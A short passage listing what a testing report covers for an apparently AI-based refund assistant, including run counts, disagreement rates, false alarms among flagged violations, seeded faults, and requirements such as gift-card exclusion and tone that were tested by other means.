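- The number of runs per message and the rate of disagreement on unchanged messages.
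- The number of violations that people read, how they chose them and how many were false alarms, along with the results of checking any sample of passed tests.
- The seeded faults, including those that no relation detected.
- The requirements that no relation tested, and how the shop tested them instead. For the refund assistant, these are the exclusion of gift cards, the quoted clause and the tone.
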